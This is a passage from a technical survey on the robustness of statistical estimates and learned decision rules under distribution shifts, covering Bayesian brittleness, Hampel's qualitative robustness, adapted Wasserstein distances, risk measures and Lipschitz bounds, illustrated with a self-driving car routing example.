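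This is consistent with the bound on the posterior. The number 0.5000 has probability Z = 0.0001, and the change to the empty-road model shifts the joint distribution by 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.000095. Dividing that shift by Z gives 0.95, exactly the posterior's change from 0.05 to 1. Finer resolution reduces Z until the bound allows a change of any size.

Owhadi and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a family of smooth densities on the interval from 0 to 1, indexed by a parameter θ drawn uniformly from the same interval. Models with θ near 1 put most of their probability near 1. After a single observation at 0.5, the estimated mean is 0.5. They then alter every model with θ below 0.999 by cutting its density in a narrow interval around 0.5 to a billionth of its former value. Each altered model stays close to its original in total variation distance, but the same observation now puts almost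 all the posterior probability on θ above 0.999, so the estimated mean jumps to nearly 1.

A second theorem covers analysts who specify only finitely many features of the prior. For example, suppose an analyst considers every prior under which the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 is equally likely to take any value. Before any data are observed, the estimate is 0.5 under all these priors. After one observation with a resolution of a millionth, it is above 0.9 under at least one of them.

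### Replies to the brittleness theorem

Sprungk accepts the first theorem but questions its measure of a small change. That measure compares two models by their distributions over all possible data, so a large change at one reading barely affects it. Sprungk instead fixes the observed data and averages the change in the log-likelihood over the prior. If the original likelihoods are scaled to a maximum of 1, this average divided by Z bounds the change in the posterior in total variation. In the example with the gap, the log-likelihood changes by about 20.7 for almost every θ, so the perturbation is large by Sprungk's measure.

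Sprungk objects to the second theorem for a different reason. The priors that share a few features do not form a small neighbourhood of any one prior, so wide disagreement among their posteriors does not contradict stability under small shifts.

Both sides' mathematics is correct, so the dispute is about which errors a real model is likely to have. An engineer who tests a sensor can learn that the model's overall distribution is about right, but cannot check each of 10,000 readings separately. Sprungk's bound requires accurate likelihoods at the reading that occurred. An engineer could justify that assumption by showing from the physics of the sensor that neighbouring readings must have similar probabilities, which would exclude narrow gaps.

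Owhadi and colleagues anticipate two other objections. The first is that the worst priors depend on the data, as if someone had chosen them after seeing it. They reply that this is true of every search for the worst prior given the data, so the objection would rule out the whole field of robust Bayesian inference. The second is that these priors are unrealistic because they make the observed data extremely improbable. To test this, they require every candidate distribution to give the data a probability within a factor α of a reference value, so the probabilities under any two candidates differ by a factor of at most α².

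In the example, the highest estimate before the data is 0.5. At very fine resolution, the highest estimate after the data is 1/(1 + 1/α²), which is 0.8 for α = 2 and 0.99 for α = 10. It stays at 0.5 when α = 1, but then all candidates explain the data equally well, so nobody can learn anything from the data. If the factor α applies to each data point separately, the uncertainty compounds. With a factor of 1.1 per point, the highest estimate is 0.87 after 10 points and 0.9999 after 50.

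They conclude that learning and robustness conflict, and suggest coarser models as one remedy. In the sensor example, suppose the car groups the readings into ten bins of equal probability. Removing 0.0001 from the empty-road model's probability for one bin and spreading it over the others raises the posterior only from 0.05 to about 0.05005. If the sensor is informative, this rounding loses useful information, because the car ignores differences between readings in the same bin.

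### Whether more data restores robustness

The brittleness theorem concerns the worst prior chosen after the data are known. *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2016) fixes two priors before the data are drawn at random. It adapts Hampel's definition of robustness, requiring that for every ε there is a δ such that, if two priors are within δ of each other, the probability that their posteriors are more than ε apart is at most ε once there are enough data.

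Robustness can fail even if the family of models contains the true one. Suppose a prior puts nearly all its probability around a wrong parameter value and a millionth around the true value. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates around the true value. Moving that millionth elsewhere prevents the posterior from ever doing so. The two posteriors then settle around different values, even though the priors are only a millionth apart in total variation.

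A prior that covers every possibility may still not be robust. If the parameter can be any real number, every prior assigns probability less than δ to some interval of length 2 far enough out. When the truth lies in the middle of such an interval, a shift smaller than δ can remove all the prior probability near it. Under the paper's technical conditions, no prior on an unbounded range is robust over all possible truths.

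Owhadi and Scovel show that, on a bounded range, δ must be below 1/N, where N is the smallest number of balls of radius 2ε that cover the range. For one parameter between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, each ball is an interval of length 0.04, so N is at least 25 and δ must be below 0.04. For three such parameters, with distance defined as the largest difference in any one of them, N is at least 25³ = 15,625 and δ must be below 0.000064. Their results favour a prior that spreads its probability as evenly as possible.

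The paper also finds that shifts with a small Kullback–Leibler divergence are safe in the limit of many data points. A small divergence rules out the damaging change, because removing all the probability from a region makes the divergence infinite. An engineer who approximates a prior numerically would therefore need to control this divergence, which is harder than controlling total variation.

If the list of outcomes is finite and the data can distinguish them, enough data will solve the problem for any shift smaller than the prior probability of the true outcome. The true outcome still has some probability after such a shift, so both posteriors will eventually concentrate on it.

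### A signal that vanishes

The results so far concern the posterior after one or more observations. The average loss of the best decision rule was stable in total variation even when individual posteriors were not, but in Wasserstein distance the average can jump too.

Let the outcome be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the context be ε times the outcome. The decision-maker sees the context and has to guess the outcome, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess. For any ε above 0, however small, the sign of the context reveals the outcome, so the best expected loss is 0. At ε = 0 the context is always 0 and no rule does better than chance, so the best expected loss is 0.5.

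The two joint distributions are ε apart in Wasserstein distance, because moving each context a distance of ε and leaving the outcomes alone turns one into the other. The optimal value is therefore discontinuous at ε = 0. *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (Visentin and Cheridito, 2025) uses this example with a regression problem, where the optimal value goes from 0 to 1. Total variation does not have this problem, because the two distributions have no pair of context and outcome in common and are therefore at distance 1, the maximum.

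For the car, the context could be a voltage that is slightly above its baseline when there is a pedestrian and slightly below it otherwise. If p = 0.1, a car that can read this signal takes Route A only when there is a pedestrian and has an expected loss of 0.1. Without the signal, the two routes tie and the expected loss is 1.

When the starting distribution has an ε above 0 (and at most 1), the optimal value is continuous there, but δ depends on ε. Suppose the decision-maker guesses +1 with probability 0.5 + x/(2ε), cut off at 0 and 1, where x is the context. This rule is always right before the shift, and a Wasserstein shift of W raises its expected loss by at most W/(2ε). Losing the signal entirely raises the loss by 0.5, which equals this bound, and takes a shift of ε, so a smaller shift can destroy a weaker signal.

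Capping the steepness of the rule would restore continuity at ε = 0 but increase the expected loss when ε is small and nonzero. If the probability of guessing +1 can change by at most L per unit of x, the lowest possible expected loss is 0.5 − Lε until it reaches 0. This loss rises smoothly to 0.5 as ε shrinks to 0. With L = 10 and ε = 0.01, it is 0.4, whereas a steep enough rule would never be wrong.

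### Distances that compare information

Wasserstein distance misses the lost signal because it compares pairs of context and outcome without asking what the context reveals. Adapted Wasserstein distance adds that comparison. When contexts come first and outcomes second, it pairs contexts x under P with contexts x′ under P′, and takes the smallest possible average of

|x − x′| + W(P(·|x), P′(·|x′)),

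where P(·|x) is the posterior distribution of the outcome given x. In the example, the contexts are ε apart. The posterior is certain under one distribution and an even split under the other, so half the probability has to move from one outcome to the other, a distance of 2. The adapted distance is therefore ε + 1, which does not shrink to 0 with ε.

The optimal value is continuous in this distance. Suppose the loss depends only on the action and the outcome and changes by at most K per unit of distance between outcomes. For each pair of contexts, the optimal values under the two posteriors then differ by at most K times the Wasserstein distance between the posteriors. Averaging over the pairs shows that the overall optimal values differ by at most K times the adapted distance. In the guessing example, K is 0.5 and the bound is 0.5 + ε/2, close to the actual difference of 0.5.

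The same problem occurs when information arrives over time. Suppose a share costs 100 today and tomorrow, and the day after it will cost either 110 or 90 with equal probability. An owner who can sell tomorrow or the day after expects 100 either way. If tomorrow's price is instead 100.01 before a rise and 99.99 before a fall, the owner can tell which is coming and either wait for the rise or sell before the fall. The expected sale price rises to 104.995, although the price paths have hardly changed. *Adapted Topologies and Higher Rank Signatures* (2020) notes that such discontinuities remain even for processes whose future depends only on their present state.

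Researchers in several fields invented distances to deal with this. In *All Adapted Topologies are Equal*, Backhoff-Veraguas, Bartl and colleagues (2019) proved that versions from probability theory, economics and stochastic optimisation all give the same convergent sequences of processes when there are finitely many time steps. They also proved that this is the weakest notion of convergence under which the value of every optimal stopping problem with a continuous, bounded reward depends continuously on the process. *The Wasserstein Space of Stochastic Processes in Continuous Time* (2025) extends the first result to continuous time.

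Under the stricter distance, the distributions in the guessing example get arbitrarily close to one another as ε shrinks, but they have no limit, because the only candidate, the distribution at ε = 0, stays more than 1 away. *Compactness in Adapted Weak Topologies* (2019) examines this drawback. The argument that turned continuity at every point into uniform continuity relied on such limits, but the bound with the constant K does not need them.

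### Recent results for contextual optimisation

Contextual optimisation is the study of rules that turn an observed context into a decision, such as how much stock to order given the weather. Visentin and Cheridito prove a continuity theorem for problems with many variables linked by a causal graph, which records the direct effects between them. The decision rule may use only the direct causes of the variables it targets. If the loss is convex in the decision and locally Lipschitz in the target variables, with a constant that holds for all decisions, the optimal value is continuous under a version of adapted distance that respects the graph.

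They also show that the best such rule has the lowest worst-case loss over a large set of shifts. In these shifts, the distribution of the causes may change in any way, as long as the causes take no values that were impossible before and still determine the target variables' probabilities in the same way. For example, if the time of day affects how many pedestrians there are, a rule based on the time of day remains optimal when the car starts to drive more often in the afternoon. The guarantee no longer holds if the school changes its hours, because this changes how the number of pedestrians depends on the time of day.

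These results matter for systems that train on artificial data. A generator can closely match the joint distribution in ordinary Wasserstein distance and still miss a weak signal that the decision depends on. Visentin and Cheridito build a generator that follows the causal graph, and report that it outperforms standard ones in regression and portfolio selection. The generator needs the graph as an input, and the guarantees assume that the graph is correct.

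In *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure*, Zhang and Wang (2026) look for the decision rule with the lowest worst-case loss over all joint distributions near the observed data. They start from a one-sided causal distance, in which a shifted context may depend on the original context and on chance, but not on the original outcome. This excludes some unrealistic worst cases that ordinary Wasserstein distance allows. For example, if the context is always 0 and the rule switches actions there, the worst case under Wasserstein distance could move each context slightly to whichever side leads to the wrong action for its outcome.

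The one-sided distance depends on direction. In the guessing example, it is 1 + ε from the distribution without a signal to the one with a signal, but only ε in the other direction, because erasing a signal requires no knowledge of the outcome. A rule that starts from data with a faint signal and minimises the worst case must therefore allow for losing the signal. Zhang and Wang add an entropy term that makes the worst-case distribution continuous, and their main theorem turns the search for that distribution into a problem that a computer can solve.

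These results all concern the optimal value or the worst-case loss. *Contextual Decision Making* (2026) addresses the decision itself by extending the bound for strongly convex losses to posteriors. In a fixed context, the best action is Lipschitz in the total variation distance between posteriors. With the posterior in place of p, the car's best speed of 10 − 8p metres per second changes by at most 8 times the shift in the posterior, and therefore at most 8/Z times the shift in the joint distribution. For the blurred shape, 8/Z is 8,000, and a shift of 0.0002 in the joint distribution lowers the best speed from 6.8 to 5.2 metres per second.

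## Decisions computed from samples

A system that acts on probabilities usually has to estimate them from data, and the data depend on chance. Suppose the car estimates p, the probability of a pedestrian on Route B, as the share of its last n trips on which there was a pedestrian. It takes Route A if this share is above 0.1 and Route B otherwise. Two cars with the same rule on the same streets can take different routes because their records differ. Such a rule is robust if a small change in the distribution behind the data causes only a small change in the probability of each decision, taken over all the samples the car might have collected.

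For any fixed n, every rule passes. If two distributions are a total variation distance s apart, the distributions of samples of n independent trips from them are at most n × s apart. By the earlier proof for fixed rules, the probability of Route A then changes by at most n × s, so δ = ε/n works. This δ shrinks as n grows, which is a real problem for the car. The table gives the car's probability of taking Route A before and after p shifts from 0.1 to 0.11.

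| Number of trips | Probability of Route A at p = 0.1 | Probability of Route A at p = 0.11 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | almost 1 | 0.50 |

A small sample smooths the jump at the tie, much as the ramp did. The probability of choosing Route A has a maximum slope of about 1.3 × √n, or about 42 for 1,000 trips and 420 for 100,000. With more data, the car chooses the better route more often, but its choice becomes more sensitive to p near the tie.

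### One δ for every sample size

The definition that Hampel published in 1971 does not allow δ to shrink in this way. Let Tₙ be an estimate or decision computed from n independent observations. The sequence T₁, T₂, … is qualitatively robust at P if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every distribution Q and every n,

if the distance between P and Q is less than δ, then the distance between the distributions of Tₙ under P and under Q is less than ε.

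Both distances are Prokhorov distances, so slightly rounding every observation and replacing a few observations with extreme values both count as small shifts. The choice of δ cannot depend on n. Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2015) use this form in *Domains of weak continuity of statistical functionals*, while Nagy (2025), in *Robust Statistical Methods*, lets the condition fail for finitely many small sample sizes.

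The car's route is not robust at p = 0.1. However small δ is, a shift smaller than δ can raise p slightly above 0.1, and with a large enough sample the car then chooses Route A almost always instead of about half the time. The route is robust at p = 0.05 because large samples lead to Route B before and after any shift smaller than 0.05.

### Why continuity is enough

A functional assigns a value, such as the mean or the median, to a whole distribution. To estimate that value, one can apply the functional to the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n observations a probability of 1/n. Hampel's theorem says that the resulting estimates are robust at P if the functional T is continuous at P under weak convergence. Nagy gives a proof for data on the number line, which runs as follows for a given ε:

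1. Because T is continuous at P, there is a δ such that T differs from T(P) by at most ε/2 for every distribution within 2δ of P.
2. If n is large enough, the empirical distribution is within δ of the distribution that produced the data, with probability at least 1 − ε/2. The same n is enough for every distribution.
3. If Q is within δ of P, any empirical distribution within δ of Q is within 2δ of P.
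4. An estimate from Q's data is therefore within ε/2 of T(P) with probability at least 1 − ε/2. The same holds for an estimate from P's data.

Each estimate's distribution is then within ε/2 of the distribution that puts all its probability on T(P), so the two estimates' distributions are within ε of each other.

The second step, a uniform version of the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem, lets the same δ work for all large samples. For example, the cumulative probabilities in a sample of 1,000 numbers stay within 0.05 of the true ones with at least 98.6% probability, whatever the distribution.

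Only finitely many smaller sample sizes remain. *Continuity and differentiability of regression M functionals* (2010) notes that Hampel's theorem also requires each estimate to be a continuous function of the data. This continuity gives each smaller sample size its own δ, and the smallest δ works for all of them.

The converse also requires the estimates to be consistent, meaning that they converge in probability to the functional's true value as n grows. If the estimates are robust at P and consistent for all distributions near P, then T is continuous at P. This is because large samples from a distribution Q close to P give estimates near T(Q), and large samples from P give estimates near T(P). Robustness keeps the distributions of these estimates close for every n, so T(Q) and T(P) must be close too.

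Without consistency, we may learn nothing about T from the estimates. Suppose T is 1 for one normal distribution and 0 for every other distribution, including all empirical ones. The estimate is then always 0 and therefore perfectly robust, but T is discontinuous at that normal distribution. Mizera (2010), in *Qualitative robustness and weak continuity*, states the theorem and its converse in full generality and under minimal assumptions.

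For consistent estimates, robustness at every sample size amounts to continuity of the underlying functional, so collecting more data cannot make a discontinuous decision function robust.

### The mean and the median

Suppose the car records how long pedestrians take to cross a street and uses the times to set how long it waits. The times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second. A fault then replaces 1% of them with the value 10,000. The mean rises to 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 109.9 seconds. The median rises only to about 10.01 seconds, the time below which 50.5% of the correct values lie.

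As with the earlier outliers, a rarer fault that stores a larger value can raise the mean just as much, so no δ works and the mean is not robust. The problem is easy to miss in small samples. If a fault corrupts 1% of the recorded times, a sample of 10 has about a 90% chance of containing no wrong values, but a sample of 1,000 almost always contains some.

The mean is robust when the data are bounded. For example, the car's estimate of p is a mean of zeros and ones, so a fault in a share s of the records changes its expected value by at most s. Krätschmer and colleagues show that limiting the possible shifts can also make the mean robust. If the times follow an exponential distribution, the mean is robust against shifts to any gamma distribution, a family that includes the exponential distributions. Within this family, a distribution with a mean of 110 cannot be very close to one with a mean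 of 10. This guarantee applies when pedestrians become slower, but not when the recorder is faulty.

The median is more robust than the mean but can be less precise. Nagy compares the two estimators in large samples. If the data are exactly normal, the median needs about 57% more observations than the mean to be equally precise. The mean loses this advantage if about 10% of the observations come from a normal distribution with the same mean and three times the standard deviation. At 15%, the mean needs about 13% more observations than the median.

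The median is continuous only where it is unique. Suppose half of all pedestrians take 8 seconds to cross and half take 12. Every value from 8 to 12 is a median. If the share of slow pedestrians rises to 50.1%, the only median is 12, and if it falls to 49.9%, it is 8. This is the same problem as the car's tie, because the median is the best guess under absolute error and all guesses from 8 to 12 are equally good here.

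Arbitrarily close to every distribution are others with more than one median, because the small amount of probability around the median can be moved to either side of a narrow gap. The median then jumps by at most the width of the gap, so a narrow gap does little harm. M-estimators typically minimise a total loss over the data. Clarke (2000), in *Remark on Robustness and Weak Continuity of M-Estimators*, shows that some of them are robust at every distribution in a neighbourhood of the assumed one, which rules out even these jumps.

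### The breakdown point

Continuity only describes how an estimate responds to small shifts. For large shifts, Hampel introduced the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. The mean has a breakdown point of 0, while the median's is 50%. No reasonable estimator can exceed 50%, because beyond that share most of the data are bad.

A continuous estimate can still break down when a small fraction of the data is faulty. The 99th percentile of the crossing times is continuous because it is unique, but a fault in slightly more than 1% of them can raise it by any amount.

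We can calculate what share of bad data would reverse a decision even when the estimate is bounded and cannot go to infinity. At p = 0.05, a fault that reports pedestrians who are not there sends the car to Route A once it affects more than 5.3% of the records, because 0.947 × 0.05 + 0.053 is about 0.1. At p = 0.15, a fault that reports a clear road has to affect a third of the records before the car switches to Route B. With these losses, a fault that reports false pedestrians can therefore change the decision more easily than one that hides real ones.

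### Value at risk and expected shortfall

In finance, there is a dispute about whether to measure risk with a percentile or a mean. The 99% value at risk is a percentile, the loss that a portfolio has only a 1% probability of exceeding. Expected shortfall at the same level is the mean of the worst 1% of losses. Wang's 2018 talk *Robustness issues on risk measures* lists value at risk as the regulatory measure for insurers under the European Solvency II rules, expected shortfall for the Swiss Solvency Test, and both for banks under Basel IV.

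One argument for expected shortfall is that it is coherent, meaning it satisfies a set of axioms for risk measures. One of these is subadditivity, which requires that the risk of a combined portfolio never exceed the sum of the separate risks. Value at risk can violate this axiom. Suppose each of two independent loans has a 0.8% probability of losing 100. The value at risk of each loan is 0, because the probability of a loss is below 1%. But the probability that at least one defaults is about 1.6%, so their combined value at risk is 100. The expected shortfall is 80 for each loan and about 101 for both together, which is less than the sum of 160.

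In *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) treat risk measurement as two steps, estimating the distribution of losses from data and then summarising it in a number. They find a conflict between subadditivity and robustness, and conclude that expected shortfall gives a less robust procedure than value at risk computed from historical data.

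Suppose the worst 1% of losses average 100, and then one hundredth of this tail, a probability of 0.0001, moves to a loss of 1,000,000. Expected shortfall rises to about 10,100, but value at risk stays the same because the probability of exceeding it has not changed.

Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, reply that this insensitivity is a weakness. Two distributions can be very close in Prokhorov distance and still have completely different tails, so a measure that is robust in Hampel's sense must be insensitive to most of the tail. They cite the financial crisis as evidence that misjudging the tail can lead people to underestimate risk dramatically. Dividing measures into robust and non-robust ones by Hampel's definition also counts even the ordinary expected loss as non-robust. They call this division artificial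 because there is a continuum of degrees of robustness beyond that definition.

*Trade-Off Between Robust Risk Measurement and Market Principals* (2011) also objects that robust risk measures always generate pathological financial positions, which it calls "Good Deals". Value at risk can reward a dangerous position. For example, a trader who sells insurance against an event with a probability of 0.5% collects the premiums, but the payouts never enter the 99% value at risk, however many contracts the trader sells.

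The two sides disagree about what an extreme observation is likely to be. Expected shortfall is badly wrong if the loss of 1,000,000 is a typing error, but if such a loss could really happen, value at risk leaves it out. The Prokhorov distance is the same in both cases, so the mathematics can't be used to tell which one holds.

### Degrees of robustness

Krätschmer and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a scale. They add a term for the tails to the Prokhorov distance between P and Q. This term is the difference between the averages of |x|ᵏ/k under P and under Q, where x is the gain or loss and k is a positive power. A higher k gives more weight to extreme values, so fewer shifts count as small and the test becomes easier to pass. They also compare only distributions whose tails satisfy a common limit.

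The index of qualitative robustness is 1 divided by the smallest k for which a measure passes, or by the limit of such values if there is no smallest one. Robustness in Hampel's sense corresponds to an infinite index. A risk measure is convex if a mixture of two positions is never riskier than the weighted average of their risks. Convex measures have an index of at most 1. Expected shortfall has an index of 1, so no convex measure is more robust on this scale.

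Another measure adds a penalty to the expected loss, equal to the square root of the average squared amount by which losses exceed their mean. If a loss that was always 0 becomes 10,000 with a probability of one in 100 million, the expected loss rises to 0.0001 and the 99% expected shortfall rises to 0.01. The penalty rises to about 1, because 10,000² is 100 million, which offsets the small probability. As the probability shrinks further and the loss grows as 1 divided by the square root of the probability, the expected loss and expected shortfall approach 0, but the penalty stays near 1.

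With k = 1, this shift is small because the average absolute value changes by only 0.0001, so the measure with the penalty fails, while expected shortfall passes. With k = 2, the average of x²/2 changes by 0.5, so the shift no longer counts as small. The measure with the penalty passes at k = 2 but at no lower power, and its index is 1/2.

Expected loss and 99% expected shortfall both have an index of 1, but the index does not determine δ. Expected loss changes by at most the Wasserstein distance between two distributions. The 99% expected shortfall can change by up to 100 times that distance, because it averages over only the worst 1% of outcomes. An analyst who wants the same tolerance for both needs a δ 100 times smaller for expected shortfall.

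### Decisions fitted to perturbed data

Many systems choose the action or rule that performs best on the data, without first estimating probabilities. *Statistical Robustness in Utility Preference Robust Optimization Models* (Guo and Xu, 2020) studies such choices when the decision-maker's utility function is only partly known. Its model selects the decision with the best expected utility under the least favourable plausible utility function. The paper gives conditions under which both the optimal value and the optimal decision are robust to errors in the data. As in Hampel's theorem, the result has to be continuous in the distribution, and estimates have to converge uniformly for all nearby distributions. Utility functions that flatten out for extreme gains and losses make robustness more likely, because they limit the effect of an outlier.

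Zhang, Xu and Sun (2024), in *Statistical Robustness of Kernel Learning Estimator with Respect to Data Perturbation*, study regularised risk minimisation, a standard method in machine learning. It selects the function f that minimises

average loss on the data + λ × ‖f‖²,

where ‖f‖ measures the size of the function and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Their first theorem is qualitative and covers convex losses. If λ stays above some positive number as the data accumulate, the fitted function is robust, provided that the data distributions satisfy a common limit on their tails. If λ falls to 0, the theorem also requires that the problem without the penalty have a unique solution.

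The car's route shows why. Let the car choose its probability q of taking Route A by minimising its estimated expected loss plus λ(q − 0.5)². If its estimate of p is p̂, the best choice is

q = 0.5 + (5/λ) × (p̂ − 0.1),

cut off at 0 and 1. This is the ramp from earlier, with L = 5/λ. For λ = 0.5, L is 10, and a shift of 0.01 in p changes the overall probability of Route A by at most 0.1 at every sample size. Without the penalty, the same shift changed it by up to 0.5. If λ falls to 0 as the car collects data, the ramp becomes a jump. The theorem does not apply at p = 0.1, because every q has the same expected loss there.

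The second result is a numerical bound. For any two permitted distributions P and Q and every sample size,

W(distribution of the fitted function under P, the same under Q) ≤ C × W(P, Q),

where W is the Wasserstein distance, which Zhang and colleagues call the Kantorovich metric. They first show that if each observation in a sample moves by some distance, the fitted function moves by at most C times the average of these distances. One can then pair each observation from P with one from Q so that their expected distance is W(P, Q). The average over n pairs also has an expected value of W(P, Q), so n drops out of the bound.

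The car's best speed behaves the same way. If the car's records give an estimate p̂ of p, the best speed is 10 − 8p̂ metres per second. If p shifts from 0.09 to 0.11, one can pair the trips so that 2% of the records differ on average. The expected difference between the two speeds is then 0.16 metres per second, whether the car has recorded 10 trips or 100,000.

The bound assumes bounded data, a loss that is twice continuously differentiable, and a solution that responds smoothly to small changes in the problem. Its constant, C, is also hard to calculate. The proof covers the set of permitted distributions and penalties with finitely many small balls and takes the largest constant from any of them. This shows that C exists but doesn't give a value that an engineer could use to find δ.

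Both theorems also assume that the perturbed observations are independent draws from a single distribution Q. This may hold when a worn sensor adds similar noise to every reading, but not when someone looks through the finished records and alters the few that matter most, because the altered values then depend on all the others.

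## Measuring sensitivity in learned decision systems

The car's optimal rule, the ramp and softmax all have short formulas, so a person can work out their sensitivity by hand. A trained model may have billions of parameters and no readable formula. To apply the criterion to such a model, an engineer has to test the model, derive a bound from its structure, or do both.

### What a test has to specify

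The result of a test depends on the contexts, the distance between distributions, the output, the tolerance and the range of shifts, none of which the published formula specifies. For a trained route planner that receives an estimate of p, a complete specification could be that a shift of up to 0.01 in total variation, from any starting point, may change the probability of Route A by at most 0.1. The ramp with L = 10 just meets this specification, but it fails if the shifts can be as large as 0.02, or if the output is the route chosen on a single trip instead of the probability of Route A.

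When the input is text, the hardest choice is how to measure distance. In *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) compare the sentences "I am happy" and "I am sad". A program that identifies sentence structure should treat them alike, but one that identifies emotions should not, so no single distance between sentences suits every task.

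Sun and colleagues instead use distances inside the network, which represents each text as a list of numbers at every layer. For two texts, they divide the difference in the network's loss by the distance between the two representations, and average this ratio over the data. A low average limits the probability that a small change in the representation comes with a large change in loss. Unusual texts hardly affect the average, which Sun and colleagues consider necessary because some inputs, such as a random string of characters, have no correct answer. But the average can also hide a rare text that matters. It also depends on the scale of the representation, which is arbitrary. If one layer multiplied its numbers by 10 and the next divided them by 10, the network would behave as before, but the average at that layer would be ten times lower.

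### What finitely many tests can show

Two tests can refute a proposed Lipschitz constant. If the planner takes Route A with probability 0.2 at p = 0.10 and 0.5 at p = 0.11, its constant is at least 0.3/0.01 = 30.

No finite number of tests can establish a constant for an unknown function. Suppose an engineer tests every multiple of 0.01 from 0 to 1, and the probability of Route A equals p each time. These results fit a constant of 1, but they would be the same if the planner always took Route A when p is between 0.104 and 0.105. Even 1,000 tests at random values of p would have a 37% chance of missing that interval.

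Tests cannot refute continuity either, because one can draw a continuous curve through any finite set of results. The engineer can therefore test the published criterion only after choosing numbers for δ and ε.

If the planner randomises, the engineer also has to estimate each probability from repeated runs. Near a probability of 0.5, the engineer needs about 20,000 runs at each of two values of p for a difference of 0.01 between the estimates to be twice its standard error.

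Knowing the planner's structure can help bound its output between tests. If its design guarantees a constant of at most 10, tests at intervals of 0.001 determine its output everywhere to within 0.005, because every value of p is within 0.0005 of a tested one. For a fixed, deterministic rule and a finite list of contexts, one test per context gives the exact constant, because the constant depends only on the rule's output in each context.

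For ordinary programs, analyzing the code can yield a constant that bounds sensitivity to input changes. The analysis by Chaudhuri and colleagues finds such a constant for a standard shortest-path program without first proving that the program finds shortest paths. It checks that no run adds the length of any link more than once, which limits how much the output of each execution path can change when link lengths change. The program's continuity needs a separate proof.

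### Bounding a neural network layer by layer

A simple neural network alternately multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. If one step stretches changes in its input by a factor of at most K₁ and the next by at most K₂, the two together stretch them by at most K₁ × K₂. The largest factor for a matrix is its spectral norm, and for ReLU it is 1, so the product of the spectral norms is a Lipschitz constant for the network.

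The product of the layers' constants can be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two positive numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. But the second layer undoes the first, so the true constant of the pair is 1. Ten such pairs in a row give a bound of 10²⁰ for a network that returns its input unchanged. For ε = 0.01, the bound guarantees only that δ = 10⁻²² works, although δ = 0.01 also works.

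The product of the layers' constants would be exact only if each layer stretched its input most in the direction that the previous layers had already stretched most. A tighter bound has to track these directions through the whole network. Castin, Ablin and Peyré note in *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works for every network. They also note that theoretical bounds appear to be much larger than the true values.

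### Verifying a rule against changes in a causal model

Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions*, do not use a distance between distributions. Instead, the engineer states which parts of the world may change. The method has four inputs:

- a causal model, which consists of a causal graph and a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes
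- the decision rule, written as a logical circuit
- the variables whose tables may change, and any new causes they may respond to
- an event to avoid, such as a false negative.

The method outputs an upper and a lower bound on the highest probability of the event under any permitted change. The rule stays fixed while the mix of contexts changes. The method has no counterpart to δ because the permitted tables may change completely.

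Suppose a pedestrian is on Route B with probability 0.1, and the car takes Route A whenever its sensor detects one and Route B otherwise. If the sensor misses 5% of pedestrians, the car drives towards a pedestrian on 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of trips. The worst case is 5% if only the frequency of pedestrians may change, and 10% if only the sensor's miss rate may change, because the sensor could then miss every pedestrian.

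A large model has too many possible changes to try them all. Wang and colleagues prove that the search for the worst case can be converted into MAP inference, and vice versa. MAP inference means finding the most probable values of some variables while averaging over the rest, and it is in general intractable for large models. They therefore compute bounds on the worst case instead of its exact value.

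The method first combines the causal model and the rule into an arithmetic circuit, a network of sums and products that gives the probability of the event. For the upper bound, it replaces each average over a changeable variable with a maximum, in one pass through the circuit. In the sensor example, the average over the two readings is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0, and using the maximum of 1 and 0 instead gives the correct worst case of 0.1 × 1. In larger circuits the result can be too high, because the maximum may depend on information that the real variable could not respond to. For the lower bound, the method starts from one set of tables and changes one row at a time to make the event more likely, until no single change raises its probability further. The final tables are a permitted change, so the true worst case is at least as bad.

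The main example is an insurer whose classifier uses a driver's age, driving history and type of car to predict whether the medical cost of a claim will exceed a thousand. A false negative is an expensive claim that the classifier predicted would be cheap. Drivers may hide accidents, choose a different car or change the cushioning inside their car.

| What drivers may change | Upper bound on false negatives | Upper bound on expensive claims |
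|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| driving history | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| cushioning | 6.1% | 12.9% |
| type of car and cushioning | 13.0% | 13.9% |
| all three | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The table shows two problems. If drivers can change their recorded history, the classifier can miss every expensive claim, because it predicts a low cost whenever the history is "None". Cushioning is not an input to the classifier, so changing it cannot alter the predictions, but worse cushioning makes expensive injuries more common.

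Total variation alone could not separate these cases. By the bound for fixed rules, the false negative rate can rise from 2.5% to 13.9% only if the distribution shifts by at least 0.114 in total variation. A limit of 0.114 would not rule out that increase, regardless of what drivers could change. Under the causal model, however, changing the driving history alone cannot raise the rate above 7.2%.

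The bounds were close together in the experiments. In one test on the insurance model, six variables could change, allowing about 10³⁶ possible changes. The worst-case false-negative rate was between 32.8% and 34.3%. Computing the bounds took a few seconds at most, but building the circuit can take a lot of computation. For one benchmark model, the circuit had 123 million connections, compared with 8 million without the ordering that the upper bound requires. The guarantee depends on the graph and the unchanged tables being correct.

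### How much change a prediction survives

*Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) proposes measuring, for each prediction, the smallest change in the model's probabilities that would alter the prediction. An operator can use this number to help judge which individual predictions to trust, which a worst-case bound does not allow. This number is a safe radius for systems that choose the most probable class, and it measures the robustness of decisions computed from a distribution. A prediction with a large radius can still be wrong, because the most probable class does not always occur.

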